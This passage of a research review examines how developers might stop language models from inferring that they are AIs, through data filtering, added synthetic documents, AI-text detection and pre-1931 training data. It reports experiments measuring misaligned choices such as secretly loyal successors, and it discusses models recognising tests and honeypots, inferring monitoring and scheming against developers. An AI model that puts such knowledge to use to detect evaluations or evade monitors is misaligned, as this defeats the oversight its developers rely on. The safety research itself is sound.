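The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The added documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles about AI safety, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

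| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, with added text about well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% |

Filtering improved the models' choices, but adding good examples improved them far more. Doing both was only slightly better than adding the examples alone. Filtering barely reduced general ability. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

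Post-training reduced the benefit of filtering. On the article questions, the filtered model then made misaligned choices 31% of the time, and the unfiltered model 35%. When the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) described the model as an AI assistant, the rates were 31% and 41%. Perhaps filtering had mainly weakened the model's associations with the word "AI", which would matter most when the prompt uses it.

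The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Training is expensive, so Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. This tendency may therefore explain some of the difference between 45% and 31%.

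More importantly for self-location, the percentages measure misaligned choices by a model that already has information about what it is. In the tests run before post-training, every question begins by telling the model that it is an AI. Even a question about being tested describes the situation and says the model is fairly confident that it is a test. The model never has to work out what it is or whether the situation is real. The appendices report personality tests, general benchmarks and the effects of further fine-tuning, but no test of self-knowledge.

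The personality tests come closest to showing that filtering removed the model's idea of AI. When told that it was an AI, the filtered model gave answers closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. That suggests its idea of AI was vaguer but still present. They designed the filter to preserve basic knowledge of AI, and a model that knows AI systems exist has the idea it needs to start considering whether it is one.

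### How well filtering lasts on other subjects

The best evidence that filtering has a lasting effect on what a model knows comes from biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, to test whether the missing knowledge would return. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Earlier methods of suppression usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression in the comparison models but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered ones.

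Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as it did after a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

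The effect at Anthropic was smaller. Chen and colleagues' filter reduced accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant loss in other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues also asked why filtering works on weapons biology when other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text can leave models no safer, or even easier to misuse. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but less well for tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge.

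Self-location involves both precise facts and a very general idea. The facts, such as how a laboratory disguises its tests or which parts of a model's reasoning a monitor reads, are specialised knowledge much like virology, and the biology results give some reason to think a filter could remove them. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about alignment and evaluation, including descriptions of honeypots, which are tests that seem to offer a model a chance to misbehave unobserved. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme or deceive. None of the three groups tested filtering on these kinds of text.

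The general idea that people build machines that write text and answer questions is much harder to remove. A model may need only a few sentences to infer its own situation, whereas passing a medical exam takes thousands of facts, so a few documents that a filter misses help very little with the exam. Suppose that 1% of a training set of 500 billion tokens describes AI systems, and that a filter catches 99% of it. The remaining 50 million tokens would fill 50,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. That is far more than the 300 descriptions of a chatbot that Berglund and colleagues used, although their descriptions were concentrated in fine-tuning and these documents would be scattered through a much larger body of other text.

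When Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced mistakes into their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, since a large model can learn the other subjects from what is left, but the model then did somewhat worse at everything. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents, and warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a whole subject from the few examples that get past the filter.

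### Inference, prompts and post-training

The hidden-city experiment showed that a model can also infer facts that no document states. Even if a filter removed every direct description of machines that can write, a model might infer that they exist from reports of copywriters losing work to a new technology, schools returning to handwritten exams and power stations being built for data centres. Advocates of filtering can reply that such inference takes ability and can go wrong. According to the forum post, a superintelligent AI might reconstruct what is missing, but it is very unlikely that filtering would have little or no effect, and its drawbacks should be small.

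Filtering out text about AI also leaves in text about forecasts, including those involved in bank runs, credit ratings and opinion polls. A model trained on this text could still make a self-fulfilling forecast in the way Maxwell described, without identifying itself as the forecaster.

Anyone who writes a prompt can supply, in a sentence, the facts that were removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested the same weakness in biology with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers. Their filtered models did badly on the questions alone but well when the prompt included the abstract. "Circuit breaking", further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, prevented the models from using the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model on the subject and provided the abstract. For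 a predictor, the danger is mostly that the facts will reach it by accident. A user might address it as an AI, or a search tool might return an article about the newspaper's new forecasting model.

Rathi and Radford think removing a subject from training data would still have one advantage even if a capable model learned the subject from its prompt. The model would have to reason through the subject at length, and if it did so in writing, a monitor would have much more to read. The same could apply to self-location. A model that has learned nothing about AI monitoring would have to work out step by step that somebody might be watching it, whereas a model that has read the research could assume this without mentioning it.

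Post-training is the hardest gap to close, because developers themselves put the information about AI back. Tice and colleagues gave all their models, including the filtered one, the same post-training, which contained about 300,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. These would have given the filtered model many examples of how an AI assistant talks with people, though its pretraining had omitted most discussion of AI. O'Brien and colleagues did not turn their models into assistants, so their figures for durability do not cover this stage. Someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology has to find suitable text, and the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make. Text that tells a model it is an AI is free, and nearly every developer of assistants includes it.

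Filtering therefore suits a base model best, since the developer can use it as a predictor without teaching it to be an assistant. But the developer of an assistant can still choose what to reveal to it. A commenter on the forum post had noticed that ChatGPT could name its developer, describe most of its training, and explain reinforcement learning from human feedback in general, but denied that OpenAI had trained it that way. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI had arranged this deliberately to make the model less likely to pursue reward.

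### Noticing the gap

A model might also be able to detect that text is missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier to tell medical words from other words using their models' internal activity. It worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as model size increased. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models were separating the types of text they had trained on from those they had not. These models did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation.

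This made it easy for Rathi and Radford to teach a model trained with placeholders to decline medical questions, but it is a drawback when the goal is to hide a model's situation from it. If text about AI produces a distinctive internal signal of unfamiliarity, a capable model could learn that its developers removed that subject, and there are few reasons to remove it. Rathi and Radford showed that an external classifier can detect such a signal, but they did not test whether the model itself can use it to reason about its training.

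Variengien (2026), in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, fears that capable models will react badly to such discoveries. The main concern is the added AI-written stories and articles about well-behaved AI. Nothing else in the training data refers to them, so a capable model should be able to recognise them as fabricated. It may also notice gaps in the data. The model may then see itself as the child in a familiar story, whose parents hide the world from it and who rebels after discovering the deception. A model that took on this role would distrust its developers and might scheme against them.

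Commenters replied that no such backlash has been observed, and that developers could tell the model what the added documents are for. One cited an experiment by Slocum and colleagues in which the apparent reliability of a source made little difference to what models learned from artificial documents. Variengien agreed that developers should be open about the documents and that the evidence for a backlash was weak. But Slocum and colleagues used only about 20 million tokens, compared with about 11 billion in Tice and colleagues' collection. They also found that implanted beliefs are fragile when they contradict basic knowledge of the world.

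Another commenter asked why a model would expect its training data to be natural. Cost, quality and availability shape every training set, and developers already remove pornography and copyrighted works. This is a good answer to the objection that any gap will look like a betrayal. It is less reassuring about self-location, since a model can still learn something from a gap that it doesn't interpret as a betrayal.

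OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides some evidence about the effect of the added text on a more capable model. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones. They then trained both to reason, without any safety training. The two copies still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions. In more realistic conversations, both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set, and in tests of AI agents at work, all three were about equal on average.

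The study found no sign of a backlash, though its tests did not look for distrust. OpenAI raised the possibility that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved, which matters more for self-location. Many of the documents describe AIs under monitoring, and one example in the study is about researchers watching how an AI responds to a security flaw. Adding such text improved the models' choices far more than filtering did in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but it also teaches a model about its likely situation, which a filter is supposed to prevent.

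### The cost of ignorance, and narrower filters

A model trained without text about AI would be a poor assistant for AI research, including safety research, and a poor source for a government official with questions about AI policy. The forum post addresses the objection about research, which matters because several plans for alignment depend on help from AI. It proposes that developers first train a model without the sensitive text, then test whether it is safe, and only then teach it alignment research under close supervision. Developers would still withhold some information from these research assistants, such as the exact design of the tests.

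This answer depends on being able to restore the removed knowledge, which could take a lot of further training if filtering is as durable as the biology results suggest. Rathi and Radford think that amount of training would be acceptable for a developer, who has plenty of suitable data and computing power, but still demanding for an outsider. They suggest a filtered version of a model for the public and a complete one for trusted users, but ignorance would protect only the filtered version. Once a model used as a research assistant has learned how developers train and test models, its earlier test results are weaker evidence about how it will behave.

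The post argues that losing data is a smaller concern, because the forums and papers in question make up a tiny part of the good text in training sets of trillions of tokens. Tice and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of their data, but much of that was probably harmless text that a better filter would have kept. If the loss did hurt the model, the post suggests replacing the missing papers with plausible but subtly wrong ones, which might also mislead a model plotting against its developers. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar in biology, with little success. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers with false information, then added the false versions to the training data of filtered models. The false papers often raised the models' scores on the tests. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that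 false claims invented separately for each paper did not produce a coherent false belief.

Several people would rather remove much less. A commenter on the forum post thought that dropping entire websites was too crude to do much good, and suggested having a language model search the data for a narrow set of topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. The post's author agreed that the broad version was the crudest one that would work and that a targeted version was possible. Tice and colleagues do not think broad filtering is worth the trouble as a way to improve behaviour, but they would consider removing detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model infer when somebody is watching. The LessWrong topic page *Alignment Pretraining* lists a research note from October 2026 whose title describes filtering "subversion-relevant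 information" from pretraining data as feasible.

A narrow filter removes less training data, leaves a smaller gap for the model to detect, and targets the precise knowledge that filtering removes best. It could make a model worse at recognising a particular test or evading a particular monitor. But it would do little to help the bank, because the predictor can guess that it is writing a forecast for publication without any information about secret test designs.

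## Restricting predictions to human authors

Developers can try to train a model to treat every text it has to predict as written by people, instead of hiding the existence of AI from it. The model may still learn a great deal about AI systems, but it should never predict text as if one of them were writing it. A filter built for this purpose removes text that AI systems wrote, such as a gardening article by ChatGPT, but keeps what people wrote about AI, such as a journalist's article about ChatGPT.

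The restriction matters because a predictor imitates the author it infers. Hubinger and colleagues think that text by people, even unusual people, is probably fairly safe to imitate, but that the same cannot be assumed of text by AI systems. Even if the training data contains nothing by a malign AI, a model that can infer that such a system could exist can predict what it would write, and even a rough prediction could manipulate the reader.

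Developers can restrict predictions to human authors by removing AI-written text from the training data. They can also label texts with their source and date, then prompt the model with labels that indicate a human author.

### Inferring the author

In 2022, Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model called text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI", and it produced a bland article about lost jobs and possible misuse. When they added "This article was written by" to the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words straight after the heading, before any article, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have inferred from its own text that an AI was writing, or it may have learned that such a notice at the end of an article usually names an AI. The example is weak evidence, because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have biased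 it toward calling itself an AI. The same prompt also gave different text when they tried it later.

They expect the problem to grow as AI systems write more of the web and as the systems improve. Someone who found an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 could assume that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a strong enough game was almost certainly the work of a machine. A prompt that calls for excellent work can point to an AI author in the same way.

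A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that AI systems write 10% of all documents, and that one in a million human-written documents and one in a thousand AI-written documents reach the quality a prompt calls for. Of a billion documents, people write 900 million, of which 900 are good enough, and AI systems write 100 million, of which 100,000 are good enough. A predictor that continues one of these good documents should therefore give an AI author a probability of 100,000/100,900, or about 99%.

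If developers remove 99% of the AI text, 1,000 good AI documents remain alongside the 900 human ones, and the probability is still about 53%.

| AI text removed | Good AI documents left | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 99.1% |
| 72% | 28,000 | 96.9% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 52.6% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 1.1% |

The same filter works well for undemanding requests. If a kind of text makes up the same share of human and AI writing, removing 99% of the AI text lowers the probability of an AI author from 10% to about 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the filter misses good and bad AI text at the same rate. A detector that relies on clumsy phrasing would miss the best AI text most often, so the probability of an AI author for demanding requests would be higher than the table shows.

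### How much of the web AI systems write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. It estimates that about 24% of all pages in the August 2026 crawl, and 33% of English-only pages, contained text that a language model had written or revised. The overall share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

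A Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. It used the same open detector as Visokay and colleagues, made by the company Pangram, on pages from the same archive. Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimate for AI text that the detector misses, but that correction would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%, even if the detector misses 28% of AI text. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from how the teams selected and scored pages.

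The share of AI-generated text is higher in new pages than in a whole crawl, which also contains many old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that roughly 35% of sites newly published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that about half of new English-language articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

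### How much a detector catches

Detectors are very accurate on unedited text from popular chatbots. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set of texts from three recent models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading language models can also detect AI text, with almost no false alarms on 9,687 human documents. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text. A filter this accurate on the open web would reduce the 99% in the example to about 2%.

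Detectors do worse on more varied text. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram detector caught 72% of the AI text in RAID, a large benchmark for detectors, but only 36% of AI text in languages other than English. Pangram's commercial detector caught 71% of the same non-English texts. On web pages from before 2022, almost none of which were written by AI, the open detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The commercial detector flagged 2 of 20,100 such pages. False alarms therefore seem easier to eliminate than misses. When Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through the open detector and an earlier commercial version, the two disagreed on 4% of them, a large share given that only about a tenth of pages show signs of AI authorship.

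Text that people and models produce together is even harder to detect. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test in which two detectors caught 91–94% of directly generated text but only 15–31% of human text that a language model had rewritten. A developer can set a stricter standard, but this excludes more human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that detectors rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", but Pangram's false alarms rose considerably when the researchers also counted the label "mixed".

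The most awkward gap in this safeguard is text from base models. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram's detector was perfect on texts of more than 50 words, except that it failed to detect text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two old OpenAI models that complete text instead of chatting. *Humanized but Still True?* cites another finding that commercial detectors classify base-model text as human. Few people publish such text now, so little of it should be in the training data. But if people began to use base models widely as predictors, the detectors would miss the output of the kind of system this safeguard is for.

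### A large model trained mostly on human text

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the most ambitious attempt so far to keep AI-written text out of a large model's training data. Microsoft AI pretrained the model, which has about a trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens of text and code from human sources, with no text generated by language models for the purpose. To clean the web data, the developers scored pages with their own AI detector, checked the results by hand and removed whole domains that contained a lot of AI-written text. A personal blog with a few AI-written posts would therefore stay in the data. Code made up more than half of the training tokens, and the code filters Microsoft AI describes target automatically generated files and low-quality code, not code written by AI assistants.

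The finished model solves 97.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and Microsoft AI ranks it among the best models of its size. A developer can evidently build a capable model without synthetic training data. Other developers may find it harder to give up such data. Kyle O'Brien, a coauthor of Tice and colleagues' paper, has the impression that other recent open models rely heavily on synthetic data and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

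Microsoft AI wanted its model to learn from human knowledge instead of imitating other AI systems. It was not trying to control which authors the model would predict. Only the base model could be used to predict human authors, because later training taught the model to act as an assistant and used some of the model's own output.

A more thorough filter would be expensive at this scale. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that checking 1,000 documents with Sol, one of the newer models, costs $27. The Common Crawl part of Microsoft AI's data still contained 24.2 billion pages after filtering and the removal of duplicates, so checking them all at that price would cost about $650 million. A developer could reduce the cost by running a cheap detector first and sending only doubtful pages to the expensive one, as some filters for dangerous biology do, but any AI text that the cheap detector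 misclassified as human would remain in the data.

### Labelling texts by author

Developers can label AI-written text instead of removing it from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting tags for web address and date at random points in every training document. A user can then request text from a particular source, or open a tag after any passage to see which source and date the model predicts. If the tags also included the type of author, developers could read off the probability that the model assigns to an AI author and discard an answer when that probability is too high.

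The source alone is weak evidence of whether a human wrote a page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com domains contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 5.8% on .gov domains. If good documents were again a thousand times more common among AI texts, the probability of an AI author would be 99.8% for a .com page and 98.4% for a .gov page. A date before 2022 is much stronger evidence of a human author, because the web had so little AI text by then.

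A human byline is weak evidence too, because people publish AI text under their own names. If every human document in the example had a human byline and only half of the AI documents did, a byline would lower the probability of an AI author from 99% to 98%. Even experienced readers can be unsure who wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues recount that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that an AI detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the researchers wrote their paper.

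An explicit "human" label in the training data would be more informative, but only as accurate as the method used to assign it. If a detector mislabels 1% of AI documents as human, a model asked for an excellent "human" document has the same 53% chance of predicting an AI-written one as a model trained on the filtered data. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that detection after publication will be enough in the long run, and suggest cryptographic proof that a person wrote a text. Such proofs would make the labels much more reliable, although a person could still sign a text that an AI wrote.

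Hubinger and colleagues also advise developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training, and to make this commitment as visible to the model as possible. A user could still put a false label in a prompt, such as the address of a journal that never published the text. The model should treat the label as genuine if it has learned to predict only its training data. If it has learned to predict any similar text, including prompts, it may allow for the possibility that the label is false.

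### What a model learns from cleaned data

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that removing AI text from the training data will reliably teach a model to predict only people. A model can learn the rule "never predict AI text" only if the rule fits everything it has seen. Any AI text left in the data contradicts the rule, so training is likely to produce a different one. The model might instead learn that AI text is rare. It would then behave as the table shows, predicting people for ordinary requests and AI systems for demanding ones.

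Even if the training data contained no AI-written text, a model could learn any of several rules from them. It might learn that the data contain only human writing, or only text that a certain detector accepts. Under the second rule, the model could still predict text by an AI that writes like a person. Hubinger and colleagues say that researchers do not understand how models generalise details of how their data were collected, so a developer cannot yet choose which rule a model will learn.

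They think perhaps the most serious problem is that a hostile AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants. A model that predicts only human authors would then reproduce the AI's message in a person's words. The risk depends on the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing. That probability also limits how unlikely a situation a prompt can safely describe.

AI systems also influence what humans write. Suppose a bank analyst checks an AI forecast before writing a report and repeats its figure of 94.1%. To predict the report, the model has to predict the AI forecast too, even though the report's author is human. Removing AI-written documents doesn't prevent this, and the analyst's report can start a run on the bank as easily as a forecast attributed to an AI.

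The model's own answer is also a source of AI text, because each word it generates becomes part of the text it is continuing. A capable predictor may therefore recognise partway through a long answer that an AI is writing. Base models tested so far have not treated their own text differently from other models' text, which gives some reason to avoid post-training. But leading models can recognise an AI author from a single text, which suggests that a more capable predictor could too.

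### The limit of human ability

No filter can make a human author plausible for work that no human could produce. Suppose the prompt in the example called for something that people write once in a billion tries instead of once in a million, while AI systems still write it once in a thousand. The example would then include, on average, fewer than one good human document. Even if a filter removed 99.99% of the AI text, ten good AI documents would remain, and the probability of an AI author would be about 92%.

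The limit also falls in practice as AI systems improve at work that people can do. Nearly perfect answers to the AIME were once a sign of a gifted student, but a model like Microsoft AI's can now produce them. A predictor that knows this has more reason to suspect an AI author, even though the task is no harder. Removing text about AI could help, since a model that knows less about what AI systems can do has less reason to attribute good work to them.

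Hubinger and colleagues discuss a simple option called "ask for less". In its strictest form, this means never prompting a pretrained model for more than a human would probably produce. Careful prompts might extend what people can ask for, but only up to the limit of human ability.

They also advise against asking for more than the model can do. A prompt for a complete solution to a very hard problem makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, with no benefit if the model can produce only a partial solution. Developers could write a series of prompts that call for better and better work, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when it no longer improves. However, quality is hard to measure for the kinds of research that people would most like a predictor to do.

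A user can also ask for less at a time by splitting a large task into several short pieces of research, each of which a person could plausibly have written, and combining the results afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues warn against putting the results back into a new prompt, because a large body of research that appears all at once is a sign of an unusual author. The total risk also grows with the number of prompts. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of imitating a malign AI, a user should expect about one such answer in every hundred.

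### A predictor that claims to be human

A predictor restricted to human authors will write as a human even when the subject is itself. If a reader asks whether it is an AI, a human author's most likely reply is "no", which may be a good prediction of the document but is a false statement to the reader. Even without a direct question, a predicted report on a bank might mention the analyst's twenty years of experience or a conversation with the bank's manager, and a reader who believes these details may trust the forecast too much. If the prompt names a real analyst, the report also attributes invented opinions to that person.

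Training the model to say that it is an AI would make its replies honest, but it would also teach the model to predict AI authors, which the restriction is meant to prevent. A developer can instead leave disclosure to the software around the model. The newspaper's website could state that a predictor generated the report and that its author is fictional, while keeping this notice out of any text the model reads. The notice would also help later developers recognise the report as AI text and remove it from their training data, which matters because detectors often mistake a base model's writing for a person's.

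## Training only on text from before modern AI

Training only on text from before a chosen date, such as 1930, excludes AI-written text because no one could yet write with a language model. It also excludes descriptions of such models, which a topic filter has to find one at a time. A developer who instead removes AI-written text page by page will always miss some of it.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, training on old text also lowers a model's starting estimate of the chance that a powerful AI already exists and is faking text. This matters when a prompt describes something surprising, because the model's prediction then depends on whether the event more likely happened or was faked by such an AI. That AI could fake any text, so no prompt can push the estimate below its starting value.

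Suppose a prompt presents research so good that the probability of people having produced it is only 1 in 10,000. If a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to there being a hidden AI that could fake such research, it should be about 91% confident that the AI wrote it. If a model trained only on text from before modern AI puts the probability of such an AI at 1 in a billion, it should put the probability that an AI wrote the research at only about 1 in 100,000.

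Some old text describes thinking machines. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* argued that machines might develop minds, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* brought the word "robot" into English in the 1920s. But a model would learn nothing from these works about how developers train, test or sell a language model.

### A model from 1930

The closest test of this idea is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie* how they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They built it to study how models forecast and generalise, not as a safeguard.

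To measure how training on old text affects performance, Talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and computing power. Talkie did worse on average, but about half of the gap disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription explains part of the remaining gap. Software had to transcribe all of this text from paper, and older programs make many mistakes. In controlled experiments with equal computing power, a model trained on their raw output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

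Benchmarks written in modern English also make vintage models look weaker than they are. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie alongside their own TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, talkie scored 49.8% and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 65.9%. The researchers then removed questions that needed modern knowledge and rewrote others in 19th-century prose. On the rewritten questions, talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B scored 54.0%.

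Talkie is still much less capable than current models. Given examples of Python code, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports that recent reasoning models do best on substance, although talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages to suit a historical setting. In one user's conversation, talkie predicted that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999.

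Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. Their announcement still described the model as planned in mid-September, and there was no sign of a release by early December. The evidence on vintage models therefore covers only models at a level of ability where few people would worry about self-location.

### Knowledge from after the cutoff

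Temporal leakage occurs when knowledge from after the cutoff reaches the model. To prevent it, Levine and colleagues wrote a classifier that detects short sequences of words that would be out of place before 1931, and used it to filter whole documents. Knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws still leaked into an early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters. Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany also leaked into the 13-billion-parameter model.

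Old collections can contain new text because a library recorded the wrong date or a later editor added an introduction and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials that had started before 1913. The catalogue gave the year each serial began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

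Luo and colleagues also mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". This is a worse leak for self-location than Roosevelt's name, because the name moves the model's estimate of the date forward by a few years, while the Google notice is evidence of the process that turned old books into training data.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. In the table, an event counts as recalled if the model gave correct information not already in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

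| Model | Text ends | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, assistant version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Talkie, base version | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, best assistant version by year recall | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, assistant version | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

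The low leakage of the last two models means little, because they also recall almost nothing from before their cutoffs. Talkie's result is better evidence that a filter can work, since its assistant version recalled more than half of the earlier events and only about nine of the 1,025 later ones. But its base version, which learned from the same old text, scored much lower on both periods, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. A more capable model might recall more later events from the same leaked text.

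When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, talkie recalled no later events, even though its developers had already found that it had learned about the aftermath of the war. A model can therefore pass such a test despite having learned something about the future. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become harder to prevent as these models grow.

Another test measures how improbable a model rates descriptions of real events. Levine and colleagues ran it on talkie with nearly 5,000 events and found that improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, and found no such rise. This shows that the cutoff had a large effect, but an average over thousands of events would hide a few leaked documents, which may be enough for a model to infer that it might be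 an AI.

### Choosing a later date

Finance researchers have trained models with much more recent cutoffs. They want to test whether a model could have predicted a stock's price, and the test isn't fair if the model has already read what happened. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The researchers asked each model to complete lists of US presidents. The models gave the correct name in 67 of 83 cases from before their cutoffs and in none of the 73 cases from after them.

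An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers to those of a small modern model only 13% to 17% of the time. The developers of ChronoGPT-Instruct attribute this mainly to the modern model having been trained on about 31 times as many tokens.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page may be much older than its copy, but the copy cannot contain anything written after that date. With about 100 billion tokens per model, average benchmark scores ranged from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model, so an earlier cutoff lowered scores only slightly when the amount of text stayed the same.

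Yan and colleagues also checked whether the cutoffs kept useful knowledge out of the models. They had the models judge whether 61,290 sets of company headlines were good or bad news, then compared the judgements with the next day's share prices. When each model judged only headlines from the year after its cutoff, a typical difference in judgement corresponded to a 0.28 percentage point difference in returns. When the 2024 model judged headlines from every year, this rose to 0.33 points. The 2024 model seems to have benefited from training on text about what had happened.

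A 2013 cutoff would exclude text about ChatGPT and the transformer while keeping a large part of the web. But by 2013 people were already writing online about chatbots, automated trading and the dangers of superintelligent machines. A predictor trained on that text could model an AI author much more easily than a predictor trained on text from 1930.

An earlier cutoff date makes the model more ignorant but leaves less text to train it on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical English, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is still a small fraction of the 30 trillion tokens that Microsoft AI used for its model. Other languages have much less text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes a collection of Polish from before 1918 with 3.1 billion words. Developers can repeat old text during training, as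 Luo and colleagues did about two and a half times, but they cannot get more once they have scanned everything that survives.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest building a dataset from present-day text that is large and rich enough to train good models far into the future. This would stop the share of AI-written text from growing, but a dataset built now would already describe modern AI in detail.

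### Teaching a vintage model to answer questions

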